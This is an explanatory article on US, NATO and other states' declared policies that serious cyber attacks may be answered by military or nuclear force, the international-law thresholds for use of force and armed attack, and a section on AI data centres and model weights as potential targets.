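# Declared policies that treat cyber attacks as grounds for armed or nuclear response

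## What a declared policy on cyber attacks is and what it is meant to do

Since 2011 the United States, NATO and several other powers have said publicly that they may respond to a serious enough cyber attack with military force. Some governments' statements about nuclear weapons also leave open a nuclear response. A cyber attack is an operation through computer networks that disrupts, corrupts or destroys systems or things that depend on them, such as a power grid or a bank's payments.

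On the usual reading of the UN Charter, a state may answer another state's cyber attack with armed force if the harm is grave enough to count as an armed attack. The United States has named military force as one of its options, and NATO's members have said that a cyber attack could trigger their mutual-defence clause, but neither has published a fixed level of damage at which that would happen.

Governments had little reason to declare a policy on cyber attacks before 2007. Joseph Nye recounts in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial that year, a dispute with Russia followed, and a series of cyber attacks then disrupted Estonia's internet access for several weeks. Russia was suspected. Estonia belonged to NATO, so the alliance had to consider what it owed a member whose attackers had crossed no border, and it had no agreed answer. Similar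 attacks accompanied the Russian invasion of Georgia a year later. William Lynn, the US deputy secretary of defense, said in a 2011 speech that a foreign intelligence agency had got into classified American military systems in 2008. Hostile cyber activity was not among the major threats on the US intelligence chief's list in 2007, but it was first on the list by 2015.

Three texts from the following decade matter most. In May 2011 the Obama administration published its *International Strategy for Cyberspace* (White House, 2011), which it billed as the country's first comprehensive strategy of the kind. In it, the administration reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by all necessary means, including military ones. At the Wales summit in September 2014, NATO leaders declared cyber defence part of collective defence. They left the alliance's council to decide case by case whether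 an attack would bring in Article 5, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. In the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, one of its periodic statements of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said that the extreme circumstances in which it would consider using nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It described these attacks by their targets and did not limit them to particular weapons.

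### Claims, threats, promises and plans

A declared policy on cyber attacks is a form of declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use force, as distinct from its secret plans. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994), a history of American nuclear policy in the Cold War, treats declarations as one of several levels of strategy. It distinguishes them from employment policy, which covers how commanders aim the weapons they have and intend to use them. Njolstad also warns against analysing declarations in isolation, which writers on nuclear strategy often do.

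People who talk about a country's "policy on cyber attacks" may have any of four things in mind, and they differ a good deal in how far they bind anyone:

- A legal claim: we may respond. The government asserts that international law permits it to use force in self-defence after certain cyber attacks. It has not said that it would do so.
- A threat: we will respond. The government addresses a possible attacker, and the threat has an effect only if the attacker believes it.
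- A treaty promise: we will help an ally. The audience is a friend who wants reassurance, though the enemy is listening too.
- An operational plan: these forces would strike these targets on this person's order. Governments usually keep it secret.

The White House's 2011 strategy includes a legal claim, a threat and a reference to its treaty commitments within five pages, so they are easy to confuse. Each is hedged. The threat, for instance, begins with "When warranted". The nuclear review is even more guarded, because it commits the government only to considering the use of nuclear weapons, and only in extreme circumstances.

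A government can plan for the use of a weapon without declaring when it would use it. In September 1948 the US National Security Council approved NSC-30, a top-secret paper on atomic warfare. It recommended that the armed forces be ready to use atomic weapons in a war and that the president alone decide whether to do so, and it advised against officially announcing what the president was likely to decide. Planning went ahead without such an announcement, but President Truman would not tell the military planners how many bombs the country had. Njolstad reports that, as a result, several war plans listed far more targets than the country had bombs.

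In 2014 NATO's leaders made a public promise on cyber attacks before the alliance had planned how to carry it out. Sanger (2014), in *NATO Set to Ratify Pledge on Joint Defense*, reported just before the Wales summit that the alliance had no cyber weapons of its own and apparently no strategy for using those of its members. The United States and Britain had spent billions of dollars on secret offensive programmes but had declined to tell NATO's leaders what they might contribute. The promise still had some force because allies can answer a cyber attack with aircraft or sanctions, but there was no worked-out plan behind it.

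### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Governments issue these statements mainly to deter attacks. Nye defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an act by making them believe that its costs to them will exceed the benefit they expect. By this definition, deterrence depends on the attacker's beliefs, so what the defender would do matters only as far as the attacker can guess it.

A careful attacker compares, roughly, two quantities. The first is the value of success multiplied by the chance of success. The second is the resources the attack requires, plus the harm from retaliation multiplied by the chance of retaliation. Deterrence by denial lowers the chance of success and raises the resources required, by hardening the defender's systems or preparing them to recover so quickly that the attack achieves little. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. If the attacker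 sees only a one-in-a-hundred chance that a threat of war will be carried out, the threat loses nearly all its deterrent effect, however terrible the war would be. Much of the argument about declaratory policy concerns how likely attackers think retaliation is.

The Pentagon describes deterrence as a combination of denial and retaliation. According to the 2018 review, adversaries must understand that aggression will fail and will also bring them intolerable consequences. The emphasis has changed over time. Lynn said in 2010 that deterrence in cyberspace would rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation. The department's 2011 cyber strategy took the same approach, partly because retaliation requires knowing whom to hit, but its 2015 strategy put more weight on retaliation.

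Nye's examples of denial include ordinary preparations such as stockpiling spare generators and transformers, which is expensive, and the inexpensive practice of continuing to train military crews to navigate by the stars. He suggests that Japan might have calculated more accurately in 1941 had it better understood how well the United States would recover from Pearl Harbor. Denial has limits, because a major military or intelligence agency with enough time and effort will probably get through most defences. In a later article in The Strategist, *Deterrence in cyberspace*, he argues that good defences combined with a threat of punishment can still change such an agency's calculations. He also counts two restraints besides defence and punishment. One is entanglement, where the attacker would damage an economy on which its own depends; the other is the loss of standing that comes from breaking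 a norm.

A government can punish a cyber attack by means other than cyber operations. At a Senate hearing in 2015, Senator Angus King complained that the United States was fighting a cyber war in which it could defend itself but never strike back. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, replied that the country could respond in other ways. Nye agrees with Work, arguing that nobody expects a country to answer every land attack with its army when it also has ships and aircraft. The strategist Martin Libicki ranks the possible responses from diplomatic and economic measures, through cyber operations and physical force, to nuclear force. A government that declares it may use any means leaves open the use of physical and nuclear force.

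The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because nuclear deterrence has aimed at total prevention and has so far succeeded. Most hostile acts in cyberspace resemble crime, which states only partly deter. In Nye's view, success depends on whom a state wants to deter and from what, and it may be easier to deter a major state from using force than a gang from stealing. A declared policy can therefore deter grave attacks even while lesser intrusions continue every day.

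### Espionage, disruption and destruction

In ordinary use, "cyber attack" can refer to anything from defacing a website to wrecking a machine. An intruder who copies a hospital's patient records has committed espionage, but the hospital still has the records and keeps working. An intruder who makes its appointment system unreachable for a day has caused disruption, which ends when the service returns. An intruder who ruins a scanner, so that the hospital must buy another, has caused destruction.

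Real cases fall roughly into the same categories. The agency that entered classified US systems in 2008 was committing espionage. Estonia suffered disruption, as did some 225,000 users of the Ukrainian grid who lost electricity for three to six hours in December 2015. The Stuxnet operation, which many observers attribute to the United States and Israel, caused destruction when it wrecked more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which ruined some 30,000 computers, also counts as destruction, although nothing exploded and a court might question that classification.

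The great majority of serious intrusions are espionage. States have always spied on one another, and the declarations concern harm of a different order. But a defender who finds hostile code in a network often cannot tell whether it is there to spy or to cause damage later, because the two kinds of code may look alike. Even after an attack, its purpose can be unclear. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, whom Nye quotes, observe that a minor power cut might be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. A government with a policy of answering grave attacks by force might have to decide how to respond before it knew which of these had happened.

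### Attribution

A state would also want to know whom to respond to. Attribution involves establishing who carried out an attack and making the political decision to say so. Lynn wrote that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not, and that the forensic work may take months, if it succeeds at all.

Identifying who is behind a cyber attack can be slow because attackers can hide where an operation began, work through outsiders, or leave signs that point to somebody else. Even after investigators find the right machine, they have to learn who gave the order, which usually requires intercepts and human sources as well as technical traces. First impressions can be badly wrong. When somebody stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis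 and an American. If the attack had caused a blackout and the government had already responded with a missile strike, the correction would have come too late to prevent it.

Nye distinguishes three audiences for the attribution of a cyber attack. The victim's own leaders need high confidence, partly because a third party might stage an attack to start a war between two others. The attacker knows what it did but cannot be sure how much the victim can prove. The public at home and abroad may need persuading that retaliation is just, but making that case can expose the government's intelligence sources. After North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, US officials at first withheld their evidence, and technical experts doubted them. The doubts eased after a press leak suggested that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks, which the agencies presumably wanted to keep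 secret.

Attribution comes in degrees, and a government can still punish an attacker without the proof a court would require. Deterrence by punishment depends as much on whether the attacker expects to be identified as on whether the victim can identify it. The Pentagon seems to have drafted the 2018 review with this in mind, since the first thing it wanted adversaries to understand was that the United States could identify them and hold them accountable. Denial works equally well whether or not the attacker is identified.

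### AI infrastructure as a target

The 2011 and 2014 declarations were written with power grids, banks and military networks in mind. A newer candidate for this kind of protection is AI infrastructure: the data centres, chips, power supply and stored models used to train and run advanced AI. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reports that a single site draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, and that training a large model requires concentrated power and cooling for long periods. Such sites are hard to hide, and they stop working if any one of several systems fails.

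Data centres also serve civilians and soldiers at once. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iranian drones put three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain out of action in March 2026, and that banking, payments and delivery services across the region failed with them. Amazon said that drones hit the two Emirati sites directly and that a drone landing nearby damaged the Bahraini one (Fortune, 2026). An Iranian news agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahraini site to learn how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs AI on Amazon's cloud, but Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) finds no clear evidence that it used these buildings, and suggests that Iran may have hit them because they were exposed, or to punish the Emirates for their ties with Washington.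 Data centres have also suffered cyber attacks, as in 2024, when Ukrainian hackers destroyed data held in one with links to the Russian military.

Wartime advantage is one motive for disabling a rival's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes another, which could operate in peacetime. Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain a military lead that leaves its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. The paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s for similar reasons. It also claims that mutual fear of sabotage already describes the position of the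 AI powers, which is much more contestable than the claim that the motive exists.

A rival might prefer to steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since whoever copies them can run it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and let the thief strip out the model's safeguards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that AI projects were then far from secure against a determined state. Copying weights is espionage rather than a cyber attack, because the owner still has the model and the data centre still runs. But a state could lose more from secret copying than from a cyber attack that shut down a data centre for a week.

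Better defences would not necessarily remove the danger of armed conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a scenario in which leading AI projects become very resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage. A rival determined to stop one could then threaten only a missile strike, and striking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would risk nuclear escalation.

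## When a cyber attack counts as an armed attack in law

A government that says it may answer a cyber attack with force is claiming a right under the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Article 51 preserves states' right to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and a state that exercises it must report to the Council immediately.

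Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of "force", and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", but the Charter defines neither term. The United States treats them as equivalent, so that a state may respond with force to any unlawful use of force. Most governments that have addressed the question hold that an armed attack is something graver, so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. They usually cite Nicaragua v. United States, which the United States lost at the International Court of Justice in 1986.

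### The Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, and armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The United States argued that Nicaragua had supplied weapons to rebels in El Salvador and raided Honduras and Costa Rica, and that its own actions were helping all three countries defend themselves.

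The judges rejected this in 1986. They used an operation's "scale and effects" to separate "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. A state that sends an armed band over a border commits an armed attack if regular troops doing the same thing would have committed one, but not if the troops would have caused only a "mere frontier incident". Giving rebels weapons or supplies is not an armed attack, though it can be a lesser use of force. The Court found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, but that merely paying them did not amount to force. It also found that the flow of weapons into El Salvador, even at its peak and even if Nicaragua's government was behind it, would not have been an armed attack.

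The Court also held that a state may use force to defend an ally only if the ally declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. El Salvador did not tell the Court of any such request until August 1984, long after the American operations had begun. The United States had also never reported its actions to the Security Council as self-defence, and the Court treated this omission as evidence that it did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

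Under this judgment, a state that suffers a lesser use of force may not use force in self-defence, but it may protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions. It may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its obligations to the wrongdoer but are lawful if they aim to make the wrongdoer stop.

The American government has never accepted the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. Koh (2012) said in *International Law in Cyberspace* that self-defence is potentially available against any illegal use of force, and that a use of deadly force need not cross any further threshold. Any response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found no other state that had publicly adopted this position for cyber operations. The American view allows a country to resist even a small use of force. It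 also means that a skirmish can become legal grounds for war, with the response limited only by tests that the responding state applies to itself.

When the United States reserves the right to use force after a cyber attack, it claims that right for a wider range of events than most of its allies think the law allows.

### Applying the Charter to cyber operations

Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser, and he gave his speech to a conference of US Cyber Command in September 2012. As Schmitt (2012) pointed out, other government agencies had cleared the text, so lawyers could take it as the view of the whole government. Koh's test was whether a cyber attack does the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would do. He gave three examples of operations that would count as a use of force:

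- one that triggers a meltdown at a nuclear plant
- one that opens a dam above a populated area and causes destruction
- one that disables air traffic control so that aircraft crash

Koh also listed the context, who acted, the target and its location, and the intent as factors to weigh alongside the damage. He acknowledged that some cyber operations have no clear physical parallel and raise "profound questions about exactly what we mean by 'force'", but did not try to answer them.

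NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia, commissioned a group of international lawyers to study the same problem in 2009, after the cyber attacks on that country. They published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and an expanded edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017. Under Rule 69 of the second edition, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Under Rule 71, whether a cyber operation is an armed attack also depends on its scale and effects, but the experts agreed that the threshold is higher. They took the phrase "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment, which applied it only to armed attacks, and extended it to the use of force.

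"Comparable" is easy to apply when a cyber attack causes a flood or a plane crash, but it helps little when one paralyses a tax office. For such cases the experts listed factors that governments would probably consider, including how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, how deeply the operation intrudes, whether it has a military character and how far a state is involved. Severity is the only factor that can be enough by itself. A highly invasive operation that causes only inconvenience is therefore unlikely to be a use of force, while one that cripples an economy might be.

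The manual has no legal authority of its own, because only states can make international law or interpret it with binding effect, but it has been influential. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, quotes Germany, the Netherlands and others endorsing its approach. Schmitt also devised the original list of factors, in a 1999 article, and co-wrote the 2024 survey, so much of the evidence for the manual's influence comes from someone with a strong interest in its success. However, the national statements he quotes are public and use the manual's language.

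The principle that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations took time to settle. The U.S. *Department of State International Cyberspace Policy Strategy* (2016) said that a UN group of government experts had affirmed the right of self-defence in 2015. The group's reports refer to an "inherent right" of states, a phrase the Charter uses only in Article 51, but they never use the word "self-defence". A dispute over including the word contributed to the failure of the next round of talks in 2017, when Cuba's delegate warned of a "Law of the Jungle". Schmitt and Pakkam consider the question settled because the 2021 report applied the whole Charter to cyber operations and the General Assembly endorsed it.

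Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's centrifuges, is the best-known real test of the threshold. It did physical damage of the kind that Koh described, but it killed nobody and its destructive effects were largely confined to one site. The *Tallinn Manual* records that only some of its experts thought Stuxnet had reached the level of an armed attack, unless those responsible could show they were acting in self-defence against a coming attack. Since the experts agreed on the test but still disagreed about this case, a government is unlikely to get a clear answer when the damage is not physical.

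### Severe economic loss without physical damage

Before the internet, states largely agreed that economic pressure, such as sanctions, is not a use of force. Cyber operations reopened the question because a single operation might stop a country's payments within hours. Published national positions now differ on whether economic harm alone can amount to a use of force, and on whether it can amount to an armed attack.

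- France went furthest. In 2019 its defence ministry said that a cyber attack could be an armed attack if it caused "substantial loss of life or significant physical or economic damage".
- Singapore said in 2021 that a cyber operation might in limited circumstances be an armed attack without death or destruction. Its example was a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure.
- Norway said that digital sabotage of a state's banking system may be a use of force, which is a lower claim than France's.
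- The Netherlands would not rule out that very serious financial harm could be a use of force. On armed attack, it said in 2019 that there was no international consensus where an operation caused no deaths or physical damage.
- Britain asked in 2021 whether the scale and effects match those of an armed attack by conventional means. It did not mention economic loss as a separate ground.

The American position is less permissive here than its general doctrine suggests. The United States uses the same threshold for a use of force and an armed attack, but the examples it gave the UN in 2021 of what would cross that threshold were death, injury and significant destruction. France might count a financial attack that destroyed no equipment as an armed attack, while the United States might not even count it as a use of force, although Koh left open the possibility that it would.

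The Tallinn experts also disagreed on this question. CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid* notes that some of them would count severe but non-destructive harm to critical infrastructure as an armed attack. In 1999 Schmitt thought that only physical damage or injury could justify self-defence, but he later came to believe that very severe harm of other kinds could too. He reports that officials in many countries privately agree, but their private opinions do not make law, and the published positions remain cautious.

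More governments are publishing such positions. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the Estonian centre. They counted 17 NATO members with their own positions as of early 2026, and ten more covered only by a joint EU declaration of November 2024. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia has said it will revise its own. Kasper and Veersalu found that the allies all look at an operation's effects, that many would consider severe economic harm when deciding whether it was a use of force, and that most still reserve "armed attack" for something graver. They warn that a government's silence on a point does not signal agreement, so France's view of economic damage has not become the alliance's.

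Outside NATO, the African Union's 55 members adopted a common position in January 2024 that follows the Nicaragua distinction. In their test, scale covers such things as how long an attack lasts, what it hits and where, and effects cover the extent of the damage.

### Many small attacks added together

A state can try to keep any single cyber operation from being grave enough to count as an armed attack, for example by disrupting a neighbour's hospitals one month, its railways the next and its ports after that. Under the doctrine of accumulation of events, the victim may judge the series as a whole.

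Under the Tallinn Manual, related cyber operations can together count as an armed attack if the same attacker, or several acting in concert, carried them out and their combined scale and effects are sufficient. France took a similar position in 2019, and NATO's leaders said in 2021 that significant malicious cumulative cyber activities might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack.

The International Court of Justice has not settled whether a series of small attacks can together count as an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, it considered whether cross-border raids amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, but said that it knew too little about them to decide. In a 2003 case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, it found that the incidents the United States complained of did not amount to an armed attack, even when taken together. The judges probably would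 not have considered the incidents together if the law forbade it, but they have never found that a series of small attacks met the threshold.

An opinion article in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, argues against the doctrine because it would give states a justification for retaliation, which the Charter's rules were meant to prevent. The danger is real, because most large countries suffer hostile cyber operations every week and could assemble a list of them whenever they wanted a justification. The main safeguard is the requirement that the operations be related and come from one attacker or a coordinated group. This requirement also makes the evidence much harder to collect, since the victim has to attribute every operation it counts.

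### Attacks by private groups

Criminals, activists or contractors carry out many hostile operations. If they act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, their actions legally count as that state's own. Koh stressed this so that governments could not avoid responsibility by using supposedly private hackers.

Control is hard to prove. The United States had financed, armed and trained the contras, but the Court still found too little evidence to hold it responsible for what they did in the field. By the same reasoning, a government that pays a hacking group and gives it tools is not necessarily responsible for the group's attacks. The government may still have broken the law in another way. France has said that financing or training people to carry out cyber attacks against France could itself be a use of force.

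Governments disagree more sharply about groups that act on their own. Article 51 does not specify who must commit the armed attack. The United States relied on it after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001, and Italy said in 2021 that cyber operations by "State or non-State actors" may be armed attacks. In 2004, however, the Court described the right of self-defence as applying to an attack by one state on another, and France generally follows that reading. The National's article takes the strict view that if nobody can trace an attack to a state, the victim state may respond with police cooperation and countermeasures but not military force.

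Even if a government accepts self-defence against private groups, a missile strike on hackers would hit the country they operate from. The United States and some others hold that a victim state may strike if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the attackers, while other governments regard such a strike as an unlawful attack on the host.

### Necessity and proportionality

A state that suffers an armed attack may reply with force only if the force is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if the state cannot effectively stop or prevent the attack without it. This condition is not met if engineers can shut the intruder out, or if the attacker backs down when threatened with sanctions. Force is proportionate if it is limited to what the defence requires, which may mean doing more harm than the state suffered, or much less.

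The conditions of necessity and proportionality apply in the same way to every type of weapon. A missile strike on the military unit running an operation could meet both, while a cyber reply that spread through civilian hospitals could fail both. Koh said that the law does not require a cyber response to a cyber attack, and the State Department repeated this in 2016. Poland has argued that if victims could reply only through computer networks, the right of self-defence would be "illusory" against an attacker that hardly depended on such networks.

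These conditions make deterrence by punishment hard to reconcile with the law. States have a duty not to carry out armed reprisals, and the Court in the Nicaragua case cited a General Assembly declaration to that effect as evidence of customary law. A cyber attack may be over well before the victim state has identified the attacker. To strike at that point, the state needs some evidence that the attack is continuing or that another is coming. Otherwise the strike looks like a reprisal, however grave the original harm. A threat to punish an attacker may therefore deter well and still be unlawful to carry out.

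### Three test cases

Suppose a foreign military unit uses a cyber attack to open the gates of a dam, and the flood kills 200 people in the town below. This is almost exactly Koh's second example, and it is hard to find a published position under which it would not be an armed attack. If the water had covered only empty fields, most governments could call it a lesser unlawful use of force, close to the Court's "frontier incident". In the fatal case, the harder question is what the victim state may do next. The legal case for striking the unit is strong if it still controls other dams and the victim state cannot quickly take back control, but much weaker if the unit has lost its access and shows no sign of trying again.

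Suppose a state's hackers shut down another country's largest bank for a week. Customers cannot pay or withdraw money, but the records survive and service returns. Under the tests that Britain and the United States have published, this probably falls short of an armed attack, because its effects do not clearly resemble bomb damage. Norway might call it a use of force if the disruption spread and destabilised the economy. France could call it an armed attack if the losses were large enough, but a week-long outage at one bank would be weak grounds for doing so. A week is also short compared with the "sustained and long-term" outage in Singapore's example. The French argument would be much stronger if every bank failed at once and wages and food deliveries stopped. If the shortages directly caused deaths, other governments would move closer to the French view. In the single-bank case, the victim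 state could still impose sanctions or take countermeasures.

The last case is a government pensions database that foreign hackers wipe. If officials restore it from a backup within days, few governments would consider this an armed attack. If no copy exists, the harm is permanent, and NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyber operations lists reversibility as a factor to consider. The legal scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whom Schmitt and Pakkam cite, suggest that an operation without immediate physical harm could be an armed attack if it kept a state from performing essential functions for a long time and could not easily be undone. A pensions system that stayed down for a year might meet that standard, though no state has published a position in quite those terms.

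It is also unclear whether deleting data, such as an AI model, counts as destruction in the legal sense. The closest discussion concerns the law governing conduct during wars, a separate body of rules in which "attack" has its own meaning. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts national views on whether digital data counts as an object under that law into restrictive and expansive ones. A government that took the expansive view could more easily argue that the hackers had destroyed state property, but it would still have to show that the loss was as grave as an armed attack.

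## United States declarations that a cyber attack may be answered by any means, 2011 to 2026

The American declarations rest on a few sentences in the *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, which the Obama administration released on 16 May 2011. Most of the document concerns trade, policing, technical standards and free expression. It discusses force only in a line on page 10, part of page 13 and one paragraph on page 14. Howard Schmidt, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, wrote in the White House's *Launching the U.S. International Strategy for Cyberspace* (2011) that the strategy was for "audiences at home and abroad", so its intended readers included foreign governments.

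### The 2011 text, clause by clause

On page 10 the White House listed existing principles that should govern how states behave in cyberspace. One is an inherent right of self-defence, consistent with the UN Charter, that "may be triggered by certain aggressive acts in cyberspace". David Fidler, in the American Society of International Law's *International Law and the Future of Cyberspace*, summarised this as a right to use force in response to armed attacks. "Armed attack" is the Charter's term, but "aggressive acts" is looser and fits the American view that any unlawful use of force permits self-defence. The right also belongs to every state, so Iran could have cited the same line after Stuxnet.

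To deter adversaries, the administration promised on page 13 to make the risks of "attacking or exploiting our networks vastly outweigh the potential benefits". "Exploiting" covers espionage, so the government wanted to deter many more acts than it claimed a right to answer with force. For criminals and other private groups, the administration planned on the same page to rely on police work and cooperation between justice ministries.

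In the paragraph on page 14, the government promises that "when warranted" it "will respond to hostile acts in cyberspace". It alone decides when a response is warranted, and it does not define a hostile act. Stars and Stripes, in *DOD* (2011), and Fox Business, in *U.S. Reserves Right to Meet Cyber Attack With Force*, misquoted the phrase as "hostile attacks", which is narrower because stealing data could be a hostile act without being an attack.

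The government says it will respond to a cyber attack "as we would to any other threat to our country". It is therefore committed to treating harm done through a network as seriously as the same harm done by other means. An attacker can infer little about what response to expect, since the United States has answered other threats with anything from a diplomatic protest to an invasion.

The declaration also says that certain hostile acts "could compel actions under the commitments we have with our military treaty partners". "Compel" is strong, but "could" and "certain" weaken it, and the sentence names no treaty or kind of act. Jason Healey, in the Atlantic Council's *Bringing a Gun to a Knife Fight*, thought the administration was preparing the ground to intervene if something like the 2007 attacks on Estonia happened again.

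The best-known clause reserves the right to use "all necessary means", listed as diplomatic, informational, military and economic. The government claims a legal right to use these means but does not threaten to use any of them. The clause does not limit "military" to conventional weapons or mention nuclear weapons, which the Pentagon covers in its nuclear reviews.

The firmest limit in the paragraph is that the means must be "consistent with applicable international law", because outsiders can check a response against the legal tests of necessity and proportionality. The government would still apply its own, broader reading of the law. The government also says it may defend "our partners, and our interests". A partner need not be a treaty ally, and Article 51 gives no general right to use force to protect interests.

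Finally, the government will "exhaust all options before military force whenever we can". The government itself can decide when the exception applies, for instance if an attack is still under way and officials think they have no time for sanctions. It also promises to weigh the costs of acting against the costs of doing nothing, and to seek broad international support "whenever possible". These are commitments about how to decide, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that a president had broken them. Answering a blackout with either sanctions or bombing could be consistent with the paragraph.

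### Responding outside the domain of the attack

The main idea behind page 14 is that the response depends on the harm. Officials first judge how much damage an attack did and whether it justifies force. They then choose whatever lawful means seem most likely to stop the attacker or deter another attempt. The use of a computer network does not by itself settle either question. Healey compared the attacker to someone who pulls a knife on a gunslinger and should not be surprised to get shot.

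The United States has a practical reason to threaten responses outside cyberspace, beyond wanting to keep its options open. When the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for a policy on deterrence in cyberspace, it wanted the department to consider that the American economy was highly vulnerable to cyber attack and that likely adversaries were less so. The threat of a physical or economic response removes some of the advantage this imbalance gives them.

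American officials held this view before 2011. General Kevin Chilton, then responsible for military cyber defence, asked reporters in May 2009, "Why would we constrain ourselves on how we would respond?" A year later James Miller, a senior Pentagon policy official, said the department had to think about "responses that are not limited to the cyber domain", according to *Pentagon says military response to cyber attack possible* (2010). He added that lawyers were still working out what would count as an act of war. The White House published this view as policy in its 2011 strategy.

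The threat works less well against some attackers than others. Michael Swetnam, who ran a defence think tank, told Stars and Stripes that small terrorist groups were more likely to attack than major states and had no clear targets to bomb. Peter Singer of the Brookings Institution said the Pentagon should signal red lines, but pointed out that nobody had traced even Stuxnet with enough certainty to justify bombing a power plant.

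### How officials and the press read the strategy in 2011

The strategy got most of its public attention two weeks later, because of a 31 May Wall Street Journal article about a different document, a Pentagon cyber strategy that was still unpublished. Gorman and Barnes reported in *Pentagon warns that destructive cyber attacks may prompt military retaliation* that the department had concluded that computer sabotage by another country could be an act of war. An unnamed military official told them that if an enemy shut down the American power grid, "maybe we will put a missile down one of your smokestacks".

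Gorman and Barnes also described "equivalence", an idea that was gaining ground in the Pentagon. A cyber attack that caused as much death, damage, destruction or "high-level disruption" as a conventional attack could count as a use of force and might merit retaliation. This was broader than the test of physical damage that Koh set out the following year, because it included disruption.

They presented the finding as the first to open the way to a conventional military response, but the White House had already done so on page 14, and the Pentagon's spokesman, Colonel Dave Lapan, referred reporters back to it. Lapan said a response "would not necessarily be a cyber-response" (AFP, 2011, *Pentagon: All options on table in cyber-attack*).

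Some coverage claimed much more than the strategy said. UPI (2011) reported that Washington was widening the laws of armed conflict and had added cyber weapons to its definition of an armed attack. In fact, the administration claimed that existing law already applied. Healey cited headlines such as "Obama Reserves Right to Nuke Hackers" and replied that any decision to use force would pass through several levels of the National Security Council before it reached the president. He expected no physical response unless an attack had killed people, caused significant property damage or done deep and lasting harm to the economy. This was a sensible forecast by an outside analyst, but the strategy contains no such list. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Releases Global Cyberspace Strategy* noted that the administration had not specified which cyber attacks it would consider acts of war.

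The Pentagon published its own strategy on 14 July. Its five initiatives covered organisation, defence, work with other agencies and companies, alliances and recruitment, but not retaliation. William Lynn addressed retaliation in a speech, saying the United States reserved the right to a "proportional and justified military response at the time and place of its choosing". In NPR's *Pentagon Unveils Plan To Defend Against Cyberattack* (2011), Tom Gjelten said the president would ultimately have to judge whether an attack was serious enough to warrant one.

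### The Pentagon's report to Congress, November 2011

Congress had ordered a report on cyber warfare policy, due by 1 March 2011, and the Senate committee had attached thirteen questions. The Department of Defense (2011) answered them that November in its *Cyberspace Policy Report*, which explains the page 14 paragraph in more detail than any other public document of the time. The report repeats most of the paragraph but omits the reference to international law from the "all necessary means" sentence. The department probably dropped it while condensing the text, because it commits elsewhere in the report to following the law of armed conflict.

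According to the report, a significant cyber attack on the American economy, government or armed forces may count as a hostile act, and the president may order a response with "cyber and/or kinetic capabilities". "Kinetic" is the military's word for physical force. An attack on the economy alone could therefore qualify as a hostile act. The department did not say how large an attack had to be to count as "significant", or that every significant attack would justify force.

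One of the senators' questions was about blackmail by a country that would lose a conventional war, which might threaten a crippling cyber attack to stop the president from acting against it in a crisis. The department replied that such a country "would be taking a grave risk", and said the department was improving intelligence and defences so that nobody would be tempted to try. It treated the right to use all necessary means as a third safeguard. The declaration is therefore meant both to deter an attack and to keep the mere threat of one from limiting what the United States does elsewhere.

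The senators also asked what would count as an act of war in cyberspace. The department answered that "act of war" was shorthand, and that the legal question was whether there had been a threat or use of force. The affected states would have to analyse the "effect and purpose" of what had happened. Purpose is often harder to establish than effect. The department also said that even if an act appeared illegal, the choice of response "rests with the Commander-in-Chief".

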